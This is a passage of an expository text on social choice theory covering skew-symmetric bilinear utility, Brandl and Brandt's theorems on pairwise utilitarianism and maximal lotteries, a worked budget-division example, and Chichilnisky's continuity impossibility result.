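Fishburn developed a theory of utility for such preferences in 1982. A skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility function φ assigns a number to each pair of lotteries. The number φ(p, q) is positive if the person prefers p to q, negative if they prefer q to p, and zero if they are indifferent. Skew-symmetric means that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q). Bilinear means that φ(p, q) is the average value for the two alternatives that result when we draw one from p and one from q independently:

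φ(p, q) = Σ p(a) q(b) φ(a, b), summed over all alternatives a and b.

A table with one number for each pair of buildings therefore determines a person's entire preference over lotteries. Multiplying every number in the table by the same positive number doesn't change that preference.

Expected utility is the special case in which φ(a, b) is the difference between the utilities of a and b. Ann's table then has 0.1 for the pool over the theater, 0.9 for the theater over the museum and 1 for the pool over the museum, which is the sum of the other two. With SSB utility, the third number can be anything. It might be 3 if Ann would especially regret getting the museum when she could have had the pool. When lotteries are independent, SSB utility coincides with the regret theory that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982.

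Brandl and Brandt show that a preference has an SSB utility function exactly when it satisfies three axioms:

- Continuity, as defined earlier.
- Convexity: for every lottery p, the lotteries that are better than p form a convex set, and so do those that are worse, those that are at least as good and those that are no better. On its own, this is weaker than the convexity in Fishburn's sense defined earlier, but the three axioms together imply Fishburn's version.
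- Symmetry: suppose q is as good as an even chance of p or r, and a lottery that yields p with probability λ and r otherwise is as good as an even chance of p or q. Then both indifferences must survive if we swap p and r.

For example, suppose an expected-utility maximizer assigns utility 1 to p, 0.5 to q and 0 to r. An even chance of p or q is worth 0.75, so λ is 0.75. Swapping p and r gives a 75% chance of r and a 25% chance of p, which is worth 0.25, the same as an even chance of r or q. Symmetry makes the indifference curves in a triangle of lotteries straight lines that are either parallel or all meet at one point, which may lie outside the triangle.

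Without symmetry, a preference can satisfy the other two axioms and be rather strange. Suppose there are only two buildings, and Eve prefers one lottery to another only if the first gives the pool a chance above 2/3 and the second gives it a chance below 1/3. She is indifferent between chances of 90% and 50%, and between 50% and 10%, but she prefers 90% to 10%. Fishburn defended symmetry by arguing that p should be preferable to q to the same degree that q is inferior to p. He was unsure whether this was a testable hypothesis or merely a convention.

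### Pairwise-comparison preferences

The simplest SSB utility functions take only the values 1, 0 and −1 on pairs of alternatives. If the two lotteries are drawn independently, φ(p, q) is then the probability that p yields the better alternative minus the probability that q does. A person with such a pairwise-comparison preference prefers the lottery that is more likely to yield the better alternative. Dora has a preference of this kind, but people who rank the buildings transitively can also have one.

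If Ann has a pairwise-comparison preference and ranks the pool first, the theater second and the museum third, she is indifferent between the theater and a 50-50 lottery between the pool and the museum, no matter how much she likes the theater. With three buildings, her preference over lotteries is transitive because she can rank them all by the chance of avoiding the museum divided by the chance of not getting the pool.

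With four buildings this is no longer true. Suppose Ann ranks the pool first, then the theater, the museum and a skating rink, and compares these lotteries:

- p gives the museum for certain.
- q gives the pool a chance of 2/5 and the rink a chance of 3/5.
- r gives the theater a chance of 3/5 and the rink a chance of 2/5.

She prefers p to q because the museum beats the rink with probability 3/5 and loses to the pool with probability 2/5, a margin of 1/5.

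She prefers q to r by a narrow margin of 1/25. Lottery q wins whenever it yields the pool, with probability 2/5, or 10/25. It loses when it yields the rink and r yields the theater, with probability 3/5 × 3/5, or 9/25. Otherwise both yield the rink.

But she also prefers r to p, because r yields the theater with probability 3/5 and the rink with probability 2/5. The margin is again 1/5, and the three preferences form a cycle.

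This is the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, described in 1959. It does Ann little harm if she can choose from all lotteries, since she takes the pool. If she can choose only from mixtures of p, q and r, Sonnenschein's theorem still guarantees a best one. That mixture gives p a weight of 1/11 and q and r a weight of 5/11 each, and it ties with all three.

### The preferences that allow a fair rule

Brandl and Brandt ask for which sets of SSB preferences an anonymous rule can satisfy IIA and the Pareto condition. Society's preference must also have an SSB utility function, but it may be intransitive. IIA applies to each set that consists of all lotteries over some of the alternatives, as in the theorem of Schmeidler and Kalai. The Pareto condition is strong Pareto for all lotteries, and society must also be indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is.

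They assume that everyone has the same set of permitted preferences and that this set is rich, which means four things:

- If we swap the names of alternatives in a permitted preference, the result is also permitted.
- People may be indifferent between all lotteries.
- The exact reverse of a permitted preference is also permitted.
- For any permitted preference and any group of up to four alternatives, some permitted preference agrees with it on that group and places a further alternative below all of them. (The theorem below needs this only for groups of up to three.)

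They prove that if there are at least four alternatives and an anonymous rule satisfies IIA and the Pareto condition on a rich set of preferences, every preference in the set is a pairwise-comparison preference. People may still rank the alternatives in any order, but that ranking must determine their preferences over all lotteries, so these preferences cannot reflect differences in how strongly people feel. A suitable rule exists on this domain, and it adds up people's SSB utilities.

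Expected-utility preferences are a rich set, and most of them are not pairwise-comparison preferences. So no anonymous rule works for them, even if society's preference can be intransitive. Allowing cycles in society's preference but not in individuals' preferences does not help either. A rich set includes a preference that ranks four alternatives strictly. If an anonymous rule works, the theorem implies that this is a pairwise-comparison preference, and we have just seen that such preferences contain a cycle.

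### Why equal treatment rules out strength of preference

Ann and Bob from the veto example show why expected utility fails. Suppose everyone else is indifferent between all lotteries. An anonymous rule must treat Ann and Bob as equals, and they rank the buildings in opposite orders, so it seems that society should be indifferent among the three buildings. By convexity, society is then indifferent between all lotteries over them. But Ann and Bob both prefer the theater to an even chance of the pool or the museum, so by the Pareto condition society does too, which is a contradiction.

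It remains to show that society must be indifferent between the buildings. Suppose instead that it prefers the pool to the theater, as Ann does. Then, by IIA, it prefers the pool whenever Ann prefers the pool, Bob prefers the theater and everyone else is indifferent. We will see shortly that society must then side with Ann against Bob on every pair, whichever alternative she prefers. Now let Ann and Bob swap preferences. Ann now prefers the theater to the pool, so society does too. But anonymity requires society's preference to stay the same after the swap, so it must still prefer the pool, which is a contradiction. The same argument, with Ann and Bob exchanged, shows that society cannot prefer the theater in the original case.

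Arrow's proof uses transitivity to extend a group's power from one pair of alternatives to all others. Preferences here need not be transitive, so Brandl and Brandt instead use a lemma that Fishburn and William Gehrlein proved in 1987. Suppose Ann has a permitted preference that ranks the pool, the theater and the museum in that order, Bob has the exact reverse, and everyone else is indifferent. Ann and Bob are indifferent between exactly the same pairs of lotteries, and by the Pareto condition society is indifferent between these pairs too. According to the lemma, the only SSB preferences with this property are Ann's, Bob's and complete indifference. If society shares Ann's preference for the pool over the theater, it must therefore adopt her whole preference, including her preference for both the pool and the theater over the museum.

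By the same argument, Ann's power to get the pool over the museum gives her the power to get the museum over the theater, which gives her the power to get the theater over the pool.

This argument does not depend on expected utility. Suppose two permitted preferences rank some alternatives in the same way, but for some lotteries p and q over these alternatives, the first ranks p above q and the second does not. Let Ann have the first preference and Bob the reverse of the second. They rank the alternatives in opposite orders, so society is indifferent between all lotteries over them. But Ann prefers p to q, and Bob finds p at least as good as q, so society must prefer p. Two permitted preferences that rank the alternatives in the same way must therefore agree on all lotteries over them.

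### Why all the numbers are equal

The rest of the proof shows that a permitted preference assigns the same number to every strict preference between two alternatives. Suppose Ann ranks the pool, the theater, the museum and the rink in that order.

Swapping the names of the pool and the museum in Ann's preference gives a permitted preference that ranks the museum first, the theater second and the pool third. The exact reverse of her preference is also permitted and ranks the three in the same order, so these two preferences agree on all lotteries over them. By continuity, Ann is indifferent between the theater and some lottery that gives the pool with probability λ and the museum with probability 1 − λ. Because the two preferences agree, she is also indifferent between the theater and the lottery with these probabilities swapped. By convexity, she is then indifferent between the theater and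 an even chance of the pool or the museum, so φ(pool, theater) = φ(theater, museum).

The same reasoning applies to any building with one ranked above it and one ranked below it. It gives φ(theater, museum) = φ(museum, rink) for the theater, the museum and the rink, and φ(pool, museum) = φ(museum, rink) for the pool, the museum and the rink. All four numbers are equal, so Ann's preference for the pool over the museum is exactly as strong as her preference for the pool over the theater.

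Expected utility cannot satisfy these equations when someone strictly ranks three alternatives, because φ(pool, museum) would have to be the sum of φ(pool, theater) and φ(theater, museum), and so twice as large as either. It can satisfy them when people sort the alternatives into only two classes. These are the preferences for which approval voting works.

We use slightly different swaps when Ann is indifferent between some options. If she prefers the pool to both the theater and the museum and is indifferent between the theater and the museum, swapping their names leaves her ranking unchanged, so both comparisons with the pool must have the same number. If she prefers a to b and c to d but is indifferent between each of a and b and each of c and d, we swap a with c and b with d.

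### What the theorem depends on

The proof uses anonymity only to show that two people's opposite rankings cancel out. Brandl and Brandt point out that a much weaker condition is enough, namely that in at least one profile, society is indifferent between two alternatives although somebody is not.

But ruling out dictators is not enough. In one counterexample, three people rank four alternatives, and besides pairwise-comparison preferences they may have preferences in which the SSB utility of the best alternative over the worst is slightly above 1, say 1.1. Society adds up their SSB utilities with weights of 2, 3 and 4. When people disagree about two alternatives, the weights on the two sides differ by at least 1, and the extra 0.1 adds at most 0.4 to the losing side, so it never changes which side wins. The rule satisfies IIA and the Pareto condition, and nobody is a dictator, because the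 two people with the smaller weights can outvote the third. The rule can keep some information about strength of preference because the weights never allow a tie.

It is also unclear whether the theorem needs the symmetry axiom. Part of the proof would work without it, since Brandl showed in his 2018 thesis that the lemma of Fishburn and Gehrlein holds for continuous preferences that are convex in Fishburn's stronger sense. But the last part compares values of φ, and φ exists only if preferences are symmetric. Brandl and Brandt left the question open in 2020, and it still appears to be open. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery (2025)*, which applies the theory to the alignment of AI systems, lists symmetry among the assumptions. Becker and colleagues do not assume symmetry in their results on random assignment, but they still describe the 2020 theorem as one about SSB preferences.

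### Do people compare lotteries this way?

The theorem says which preferences allow a fair rule, not which ones people have. There is good evidence that people violate expected utility. The most famous example is due to the economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 asked people to make two choices like these:

| Choice | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
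| Second | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |

Many people choose the certain million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second, which no expected-utility preference allows.

This counts against expected utility, but it does not support pairwise comparison. In the first choice, option 2 yields more than option 1 with probability 10% and less with probability 1%, so a person with a pairwise-comparison preference takes option 2. In the second choice, option 2 yields more with probability 10% and option 1 yields more with probability 11% × 90%, or 9.9%, so this person again takes option 2. Pairwise comparison gets the first choice wrong because it ignores how much worse nothing is than a million.

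Other experiments are more favorable. Lotteries over three ranked prizes can be drawn in a triangle, with the chance of the worst prize on the horizontal axis and the chance of the best on the vertical axis. Pairwise comparison predicts that indifference lines in this triangle fan in, becoming steadily flatter as the best prize becomes more likely and the worst less likely. Pavlo Blavatskyy, who gave axioms for these preferences in 2006, cites extensive evidence of this pattern, although Allais's choices fit the opposite one. David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna tested the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox in 2018, and Brandl and Brandt report that the experiment gave significant evidence for pairwise-comparison preferences. So some people do seem to choose the lottery that is more likely to give the better prize, at least between some lotteries, but the theorem requires everyone to do so for all lotteries.

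The assumption is harder to defend when mixtures stand for divided budgets instead of lotteries. Suppose a delegate ranks four budget proposals A, B, C and D in that order. Under pairwise comparison, the delegate must be indifferent between C and a budget halfway between A and D, and must prefer a budget of two-thirds A and one-third C to B. If the second mixture is a lottery, it at least has a two-thirds chance of producing something the delegate prefers to B. Dividing a budget involves no random draw, and a delegate who likes A and dislikes D may have any of several opinions about the spending levels in between. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that SSB preferences leave no room for diminishing returns to spending on a department, or for departments that work better together.

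## Lotteries with intransitive preferences: the one rule that treats everyone alike

If everyone has pairwise-comparison preferences, adding up people's SSB utilities gives an anonymous rule that satisfies IIA and the Pareto condition. Brandl and Brandt also proved that this is the only such rule when there are at least five alternatives. It ranks the alternatives by majority vote, and it still has a best lottery when majorities form a cycle.

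### Adding up pairwise comparisons

In a pairwise-comparison preference, φ(a, b) is always 1, 0 or −1. Suppose the permitted preferences are all of this kind and form a rich set, and let IIA and the Pareto condition have the same meaning as in the last section. Brandl and Brandt's theorem is that if there are at least five alternatives and a rule satisfies both conditions, then every person i has a fixed positive weight wᵢ, and society's preference has the SSB utility function

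φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ.

If the rule is also anonymous, the weights must be equal. Brandl and Brandt call the rule with equal weights pairwise utilitarianism.

With equal weights, φ(a, b) is the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a, so society ranks any two alternatives by majority vote. To compare two lotteries, we draw an alternative from each and average the majority margin between them over all possible draws. *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility* (Brandt, 2026) gives an equivalent description in which we also pick a person at random, and society prefers the lottery whose outcome this person is more likely to prefer.

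Without anonymity, Ann's weight might exceed everyone else's combined. She would then decide every comparison between two alternatives, but not every comparison between lotteries. Suppose she ranks the pool first, the theater second and the museum third, while everyone else ranks the theater first. She slightly prefers a lottery with a 51% chance of the pool and a 49% chance of the museum to the theater. Her φ is 0.02 and everyone else's is −1, so society prefers the theater unless her weight is at least 50 times that of the others combined. However large her weight is, there is some lottery of this kind that she prefers to the theater but society does not, so nobody is a dictator over all lotteries.

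### Outline of the proof

The proof measures the strength of society's preferences by comparing alternatives with one that everyone ranks last. It uses Fishburn and Gehrlein's lemma from the last section. If each person has a given preference, its exact reverse or complete indifference, then society also has one of these three, and all of society's strict comparisons between alternatives are equally strong.

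Suppose first that everyone prefers both a and b to c. Add an alternative x that everyone ranks below c. Everyone ranks a, c and x in that order, so φ(a, c) = φ(c, x) for society. For the same reason, φ(b, c) = φ(c, x), so society prefers a to c exactly as strongly as it prefers b to c. By IIA, this holds whether or not x exists.

Now suppose that Ann prefers a to b and c to d, everyone else has the opposite preferences on both pairs, and everyone ranks a fifth alternative, e, last. By the previous step, society prefers each of the other four to e by the same amount, which we can set to 1. In a second profile, Ann ranks the alternatives a, b, c, d, e and everyone else ranks them d, c, b, a, e. Everyone's preference over the first four is then either Ann's or its reverse, so φ(a, b) = φ(c, d). Everyone ranks a, b and e the same way in both profiles, and likewise c, d and e. By IIA, φ(a, b)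 and φ(c, d) each have the same value in both profiles, so they are equal in the first one too.

Society's preference between two alternatives therefore depends only on which people prefer each one. Let g(Ann) be the value of φ(a, b) when only Ann prefers a to b and everyone else prefers b to a.

The last step shows that these values come from adding up weights. Suppose three people rank five alternatives like this:

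| Person | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Ann | x, a, b, c, y |
| Bob | b, y, c, x, a |
| Carol | c, x, a, y, b |

One lottery gives x or y with equal chance, and another gives a, b and c a third each. There are six equally likely pairs of outcomes, and each person prefers the first lottery's outcome in three pairs and the second's in the other three. All three people are indifferent between the lotteries. By the Pareto condition society is too, so its values for the six pairs must add up to zero.

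- All three prefer x to a, which gives 1.
- Ann alone prefers x to c, which gives g(Ann).
- Bob alone prefers y to a and y to c, which gives 2g(Bob).
- Bob alone prefers b to x, which gives −g(Bob).
- Carol alone prefers y to b, which gives g(Carol).

So g(Ann) + g(Bob) + g(Carol) = −1. If we define each person's weight as (1 + g)/2, the three weights add to 1, and g(Ann) is Ann's weight minus the weights of Bob and Carol. The same argument works with groups in place of the three people, and a similar profile shows that indifferent people count for neither side.

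The weights must be positive. Suppose some are not, and that the people with zero or negative weights prefer both a and b to c, while everyone else ranks a above c and c above b. Everyone else is then indifferent between c and an even chance of a or b, while the first group prefers the even chance. The Pareto condition requires society to prefer it too, but the weighted sum is not positive, so society does not.

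With only four alternatives, the axioms do not force society to measure the margins of different pairs on the same scale. In Brandl and Brandt's counterexample, the margin is 4 for a over b, 2 for c over d and 0 for every other pair, and people's preferences are so varied that the Pareto condition has no effect. Society could treat the margins of 4 and 2 as equal in this one profile and add up utilities in all others. Any set of three alternatives includes only one of the two pairs, so the change does not affect society's preference over lotteries on that set, and the rule satisfies IIA. But society becomes indifferent between an even chance of a or d and an even chance of b or c, whereas adding up utilities favors a or d.

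### Condorcet's cycle

For Condorcet's three voters, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by one vote. A lottery that picks A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c has an average margin of a − c against B, b − a against C, and c − b against A. At least one of these margins is negative unless a, b and c are equal, so the only unbeaten lottery gives each policy a probability of one third.

When the margins differ, the options get different chances. Brandt gives an example with 12 voters in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*. Four voters rank the options a, b, c, three rank them b, c, a, and five rank them c, a, b, so a beats b by 6 votes, b beats c by 2, and c beats a by 4. The unbeaten lottery gives a chance of 1/6 to a, 1/3 to b and 1/2 to c. In a cycle of three options, each option's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. Option c gets the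 largest chance because the only option that beats it, b, loses heavily to a.

### Dividing a national budget

Brandl and Brandt illustrate their rule with 100 delegates who divide a country's tax revenue among four departments. Four parties have each proposed a budget. The last row shows the budget the rule selects.

| Proposal | Education | Transportation | Health | Military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
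| A | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Result | 25.0% | 26.7% | 30.0% | 18.3% |

The delegates rank the proposals as follows:

| Delegates | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

A beats B by 70 votes to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45. D loses to A and C by 90 to 10 but beats B by 55 to 45. Every proposal therefore loses to another.

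To find the best mixture, we set D aside and use the cycle among A, B and C. Each alternative's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, which is 10 for B and C, 10 for C and A, and 40 for A and B. The best mixture is therefore 1/6 A + 1/6 B + 2/3 C.

This table gives the margin of each row against each column:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | −10 | 80 |
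| B | −40 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| C | 10 | −10 | 0 | 80 |
| D | −80 | 10 | −80 | 0 |
| Mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65 |

The last row is the weighted average of the rows for A, B and C. For example, the entry against A is 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × (−40) + 2/3 × 10 = 0. The mixture ties with A, B and C and beats D by 65. Its margin against any other mixture is 65 times the weight that mixture gives D, which is never negative, so nothing beats it.

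This is the only unbeaten mixture. Any mixture that gives D some weight loses to it, and any mixture of A, B and C with different weights loses to at least one of the three.

The mixture gives education (40 + 30 + 4 × 20)/6 = 25% of the budget, and the same calculation gives the other shares. The result stays the same if the party behind D withdraws its proposal. It also stays the same if a law caps military spending at 20%, because the mixture satisfies the cap and, as the last section explained, a best element stays best when the feasible set shrinks.

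"Unbeaten" refers to averaged margins, not to a vote between two budgets. In a vote between the mixture and B, the 25, the 20 and the 10 would all choose B, which would win by 55 to 45. The average margin is still zero because the 25 prefer B less clearly than the 45 prefer the mixture. Under the mixture, the 45 have a 5/6 chance of a proposal they like better than B and no chance of a worse one. The 25 have a 1/6 chance of a better proposal than B and a 2/3 chance of a worse one. Brandl and Brandt point out that ordinary majority voting on lotteries, which Richard Zeckhauser studied in 1969, may leave no lottery unbeaten.

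### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats on average margins. Peter Fishburn proposed choosing such lotteries in 1984. Germain Kreweras had proposed a version in 1965 that counts only which side wins each vote, not the margin. In the budget example, Kreweras's version gives A, B and C a one-third chance each, so education gets 30% and the military 16.7%. *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 2018) compares rules of this type and finds that only those that use the margins are Pareto efficient.

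Maximal lotteries are also the optimal strategies in a game that *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) calls the Condorcet game. Two players each pick an alternative, possibly at random, and each player's payoff is the share of voters who prefer their alternative to the other player's. The game is symmetric, so a player who uses a maximal lottery can expect at least half of the votes whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a strategy exists, and linear programming finds it quickly. Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton showed in 1997 that there is exactly one maximal lottery if the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent between any two alternatives.

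If one alternative beats every other by majority vote, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. The rule therefore uses chance only when every alternative loses to or ties with another.

### Merged electorates and near-copies

In 2016 Brandl, Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig derived maximal lotteries from two other conditions. One of these, population-consistency, requires that if two separate electorates choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. Maximal lotteries satisfy this condition because margins add up, so a lottery with no negative margin in either electorate has none in the combined one.

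Composition-consistency concerns near-copies of an alternative. Suppose a party submits C′, which differs from C only by a few million, and every delegate ranks C and C′ next to each other. The weights of A and B must then stay at 1/6 each, and C and C′ must split the remaining 2/3 in the same proportions as if they were the only two alternatives. Under pairwise utilitarianism, whichever of the two a majority prefers gets the whole 2/3, so a party cannot gain weight by submitting several versions of its proposal.

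No deterministic rule satisfies both conditions. Random dictatorship satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. Cubing every margin gives a rule that satisfies composition-consistency but not population-consistency, and in the budget example it would raise C's weight from 67% to 97%.

The 2016 theorem described an electorate only by the fraction of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extended it to electorates with a finite number of voters. They proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both conditions and a few basic ones, such as that replicating the whole electorate doesn't change the result. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of possible alternatives. With any finite supply, other rules can satisfy the conditions too.

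These theorems use only people's rankings of the alternatives, and none of their conditions refers to preferences over lotteries. They therefore support maximal lotteries even for someone who doubts that people have pairwise-comparison preferences.

### Abstaining and lying

The no-show paradox occurs when a voter does better by staying home. Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least 4 alternatives and 25 voters, it affects every rule that picks a single alternative and picks one that beats all others whenever one exists. Later work lowered the number of voters to 12. Brandt reports that maximal lotteries avoid the paradox if voters have pairwise-comparison preferences.

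To see why, let p be the maximal lottery without Ann's vote and q the one with it. Without Ann, the others' total margin for p over q is at least zero, because nothing beats p. With Ann, the total margin for q over p is at least zero, because nothing beats q. Her φ(q, p) is therefore at least as large as the others' margin for p over q, so it is not negative, and she finds q at least as good as p.

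A delegate can still gain by lying. Suppose one of the 25 delegates who rank the proposals A, B, C, D reports B, A, C, D. The margin of A over B falls from 40 to 38, and the weights are now in the ratio 10 : 10 : 38. C's share drops from 66.7% to 65.5%, and A and B, which this delegate prefers to C, gain equally. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker found that the margin-based rules are among the most manipulable of their kind. But a 2018 theorem by Haris Aziz and colleagues implies that other fair rules are vulnerable too. When there are at least three people and three alternatives, and people with pairwise-comparison preferences may be indifferent between alternatives, someone can sometimes gain by lying under every efficient rule that treats all people and all alternatives alike.

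### Leaving a decision to chance

Many people would object to choosing a law or a building by lot. Whichever policy the lottery picks for Condorcet's three voters, two of them would prefer another and might demand a new vote. They might do the same however the policy was chosen.

A rule that treats all voters and all alternatives alike must sometimes use a lottery, though. Suppose a rule picked A with certainty for Condorcet's profile. If we rename A as B, B as C, and C as A, the profile contains the same three rankings, held by different voters. The rule must now pick B if it treats the alternatives alike, but it must still pick A if it treats the voters alike, so it cannot do both. Brandt notes in his 2017 survey *Rolling the Dice* that Moulin worked out for which numbers of voters and alternatives this conflict arises.

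The draw is unnecessary if the alternatives can share something divisible. A town with one hall could use it for concerts, sports and exhibitions for a third of the year each. Similarly, the delegates could divide a party's budget in proportion to the lottery's probabilities. But this relies on the doubtful assumption that people compare divisions of money or time as if they were lotteries.

Mixtures of budgets also require affinely independent proposals, meaning that no proposal is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights allowed. Suppose a fifth party proposes a budget halfway between A and D. As we saw, the 25 delegates who rank the proposals A, B, C, D must be indifferent between C and this budget if they regard it as a mixture, but they may rank it anywhere if they regard it as a separate proposal.

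The shares of four departments add up to 100%, so three of them determine the fourth, and at most four budgets can be affinely independent. The theorem that singles out pairwise utilitarianism needs five that are, so it requires at least five departments. With four, the rule still satisfies all the conditions, but the theorem does not show that it is the only rule that does.

We could instead treat the departments as the alternatives, since every budget corresponds to exactly one mixture of them. However, a delegate with pairwise-comparison preferences would then want to give all the money to their favorite department.

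### Strength of preference

Pairwise utilitarianism ignores how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. Ann and Bob, from the earlier example, rank the pool, the theater and the museum in opposite orders, but each likes the theater almost as much as their favorite. Every margin is zero, so every lottery is maximal. The rule may choose an even chance of the pool or the museum, although Ann and Bob would both prefer the theater.

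The theorem's assumptions rule this out, because Ann and Bob would be indifferent between the two. But anyone who thinks people care about more than the ranking will see this as a serious flaw. For this reason, the LessWrong discussion of *geometrically maximal lottery lotteries exist* favors a different rule, which draws a lottery at random and takes account of the risks each voter would accept. By the theorem of the last section, such a rule must violate anonymity, IIA or the Pareto condition, or fail to give society an SSB utility function.

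Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their rule is no more utilitarian than approval voting or the Borda count (the scoring rule from Arrow's example of the club). Society's preferences between alternatives differ in strength, although individuals' preferences do not. Society prefers A to B four times as strongly as it prefers B to C, because the margins are 40 and 10. Without this difference, A, B and C would get equal weights.

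### What the weaker independence condition allows

The rule would violate IIA for every pair of lotteries. Suppose the 45 delegates who rank the proposals C, A, D, B change their ranking to C, D, B, A. They still prefer the mixture 1/6 A + 1/6 B + 2/3 C to B, and the other delegates' preferences stay the same. But the mixture now gives the 45 a proposal they prefer to B with probability 2/3 and one they like less than B with probability 1/6, so their φ falls from 5/6 to 1/2. The total margin falls by 15, so society, which was indifferent, now prefers B.

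Brandl and Brandt can reply that whenever the mixture and B are both available, so are A and C, which makes preferences over A relevant. This reply is convincing if the delegates can choose any mixture, but less so if a committee prepares two finished budgets and asks for a final vote between them.

The choice can also change a lot when a proposal is added or withdrawn. If the party behind A withdraws, that leaves a cycle in which B beats C by 10, C beats D by 80 and D beats B by 10. B's weight rises from 17% to 80%, C's falls from 67% to 10%, and D's is 10%, although no delegate has changed their mind about B, C or D. Health spending rises from 30% to 37%, and transportation falls from 26.7% to 14%. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives a smaller example. A majority prefers a₁ to a₂, so a₂ has no chance of being chosen until a third option completes a cycle and raises a₂'s chance to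 1/3.

Neither example violates IIA, which restricts only how society's preference depends on people's preferences. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) distinguishes IIA from menu independence, under which removing some options does not change how society evaluates the others. Pairwise utilitarianism also satisfies menu independence, because the margins among B, C and D are the same with or without A. Removing A changes only the best mixture, because the previous one included A.

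### No ranking of all outcomes

Arrow wanted a ranking of all social states, and pairwise utilitarianism does not provide one. The best budget beats only mixtures that include D and ties with A, B and C, which still form a cycle. If that budget is impractical and the delegates have to adopt one of the original proposals, the rule does not identify a best one. It also cannot guide gradual reform, because society prefers to move from A to C, then to B, and then back to A.

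Brandl and Brandt reply that choosing well does not require a ranking. They cite Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who in 2009 defended an intransitive notion of welfare because it ensures that some option is best in every finite set. A maximal lottery is a good answer when the delegates must make one decision and can mix the proposals freely. The rule is less useful for comparing two given states of an economy.

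### Small changes in votes

The best mixture can change abruptly when a few people change their votes. In the budget example, suppose some of the 25 delegates who rank the proposals in the order A, B, C, D move C ahead of B. If four do so, B still beats C by 2 votes, and the mixture gives about 4% to A, 19% to B and 77% to C. If six do so, C beats every other proposal and gets 100%. The two extra switches change society's preference only slightly, moving the margin between B and C by four votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses maximal lotteries to compare AI models, finds the same sensitivity to the mix of voters and proposes choosing the lottery with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible mixes.

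## Requiring the aggregation rule itself to be continuous

When a few delegates change their votes, pairwise utilitarianism may select a very different mixture, but society's preference changes only a little. Graciela Chichilnisky's *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences* (1980) requires this continuity instead of IIA. It finds another impossibility, which it traces to the shape of the set of possible preferences. If that set is convex, however, a continuous rule can treat everyone alike, even in some cases where IIA leads to a dictator.

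### Two kinds of continuity

So far, continuity has mostly been a property of a single preference. An aggregation rule is continuous if a small change in people's preferences changes society's preference only slightly. Suppose a council adopts Ann's preference over library budgets if her peak is below 5 million dollars, and Bob's otherwise. Society's preference is continuous whenever both of theirs are. But if Bob's peak is 10 million and Ann's rises from 4.99 to 5 million, society's peak jumps from 4.99 to 10 million, so the rule is not continuous. Conversely, a dictatorship is a continuous rule even if the dictator's preference is discontinuous.

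IIA and continuity both limit how far society's preference can differ between profiles. Under IIA, society's ranking of x and y changes only if somebody's does. Under continuity, it may change even if nobody's does, but society's preference as a whole moves only a little if everyone's does. Neither condition implies the other. (Schmeidler and Kalai assumed both in their theorem about lotteries.)

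Defining "a little" requires a distance between preferences. Chichilnisky considered smooth preferences without a best point and represented each by an arrow at every alternative, pointing in the direction in which utility rises fastest. Every arrow has length 1 because only the ranking matters. Two preferences are close if their arrows nearly agree at every alternative. Redekop also used topology, the branch of mathematics that studies such notions of closeness, but to measure how large a set of preferences is.

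Chichilnisky proved that with two or more goods and at least two people, no rule for these preferences is continuous and anonymous and also respects unanimity. A rule respects unanimity if, when everyone has the same preference, society adopts it. This is weaker than the Pareto condition, but anonymity is stronger than non-dictatorship.

### Two people on a circle

Suppose Ann and Bob have linear preferences over library services and parkland. On a map of the policies, let east mean more library services and north more parkland. Someone with a linear preference wants to move in the same direction from every policy, so a compass direction describes the preference completely. If Ann's direction is northeast, she ranks policies by how far northeast they lie. Library services and parkland cost money, so people may want less of one or both, and every direction is possible. The possible preferences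 therefore form a circle.

One simple rule adds the two arrows and takes the direction of the sum, but it is not continuous. If Ann wants to go east and Bob north, society goes northeast. If Bob wants to go west instead, the arrows cancel and the sum has no direction. As he turns from slightly north of west to slightly south of west, society's direction jumps from nearly north to nearly south. The following argument shows that every anonymous rule that respects unanimity has a jump somewhere.

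1. Keep Bob's direction at east, and let Ann's turn once around the circle, from east back to east. If the rule is continuous, society's direction moves without jumps and ends where it started, so it makes some whole number of turns, k. This number may be zero, or negative if society turns the other way.
2. Now keep Ann's direction at east and let Bob's turn once. By anonymity, society again makes k turns. If Ann and Bob turn one after the other, society makes 2k turns.
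3. If they turn together, they always agree, so by unanimity society turns with them and makes exactly one turn.
4. We can get from the second case to the third by letting Bob start earlier and earlier, until he starts at the same time as Ann. Society's path changes gradually as we do this. A whole number cannot change gradually, so the number of turns stays the same, and 2k = 1.

No whole number satisfies this equation. As Chichilnisky put it in *Social choice and game theory* (1983), the assumptions imply that "1 is an even number". With n ≥ 2 people the equation is nk = 1, which also has no whole-number solution.

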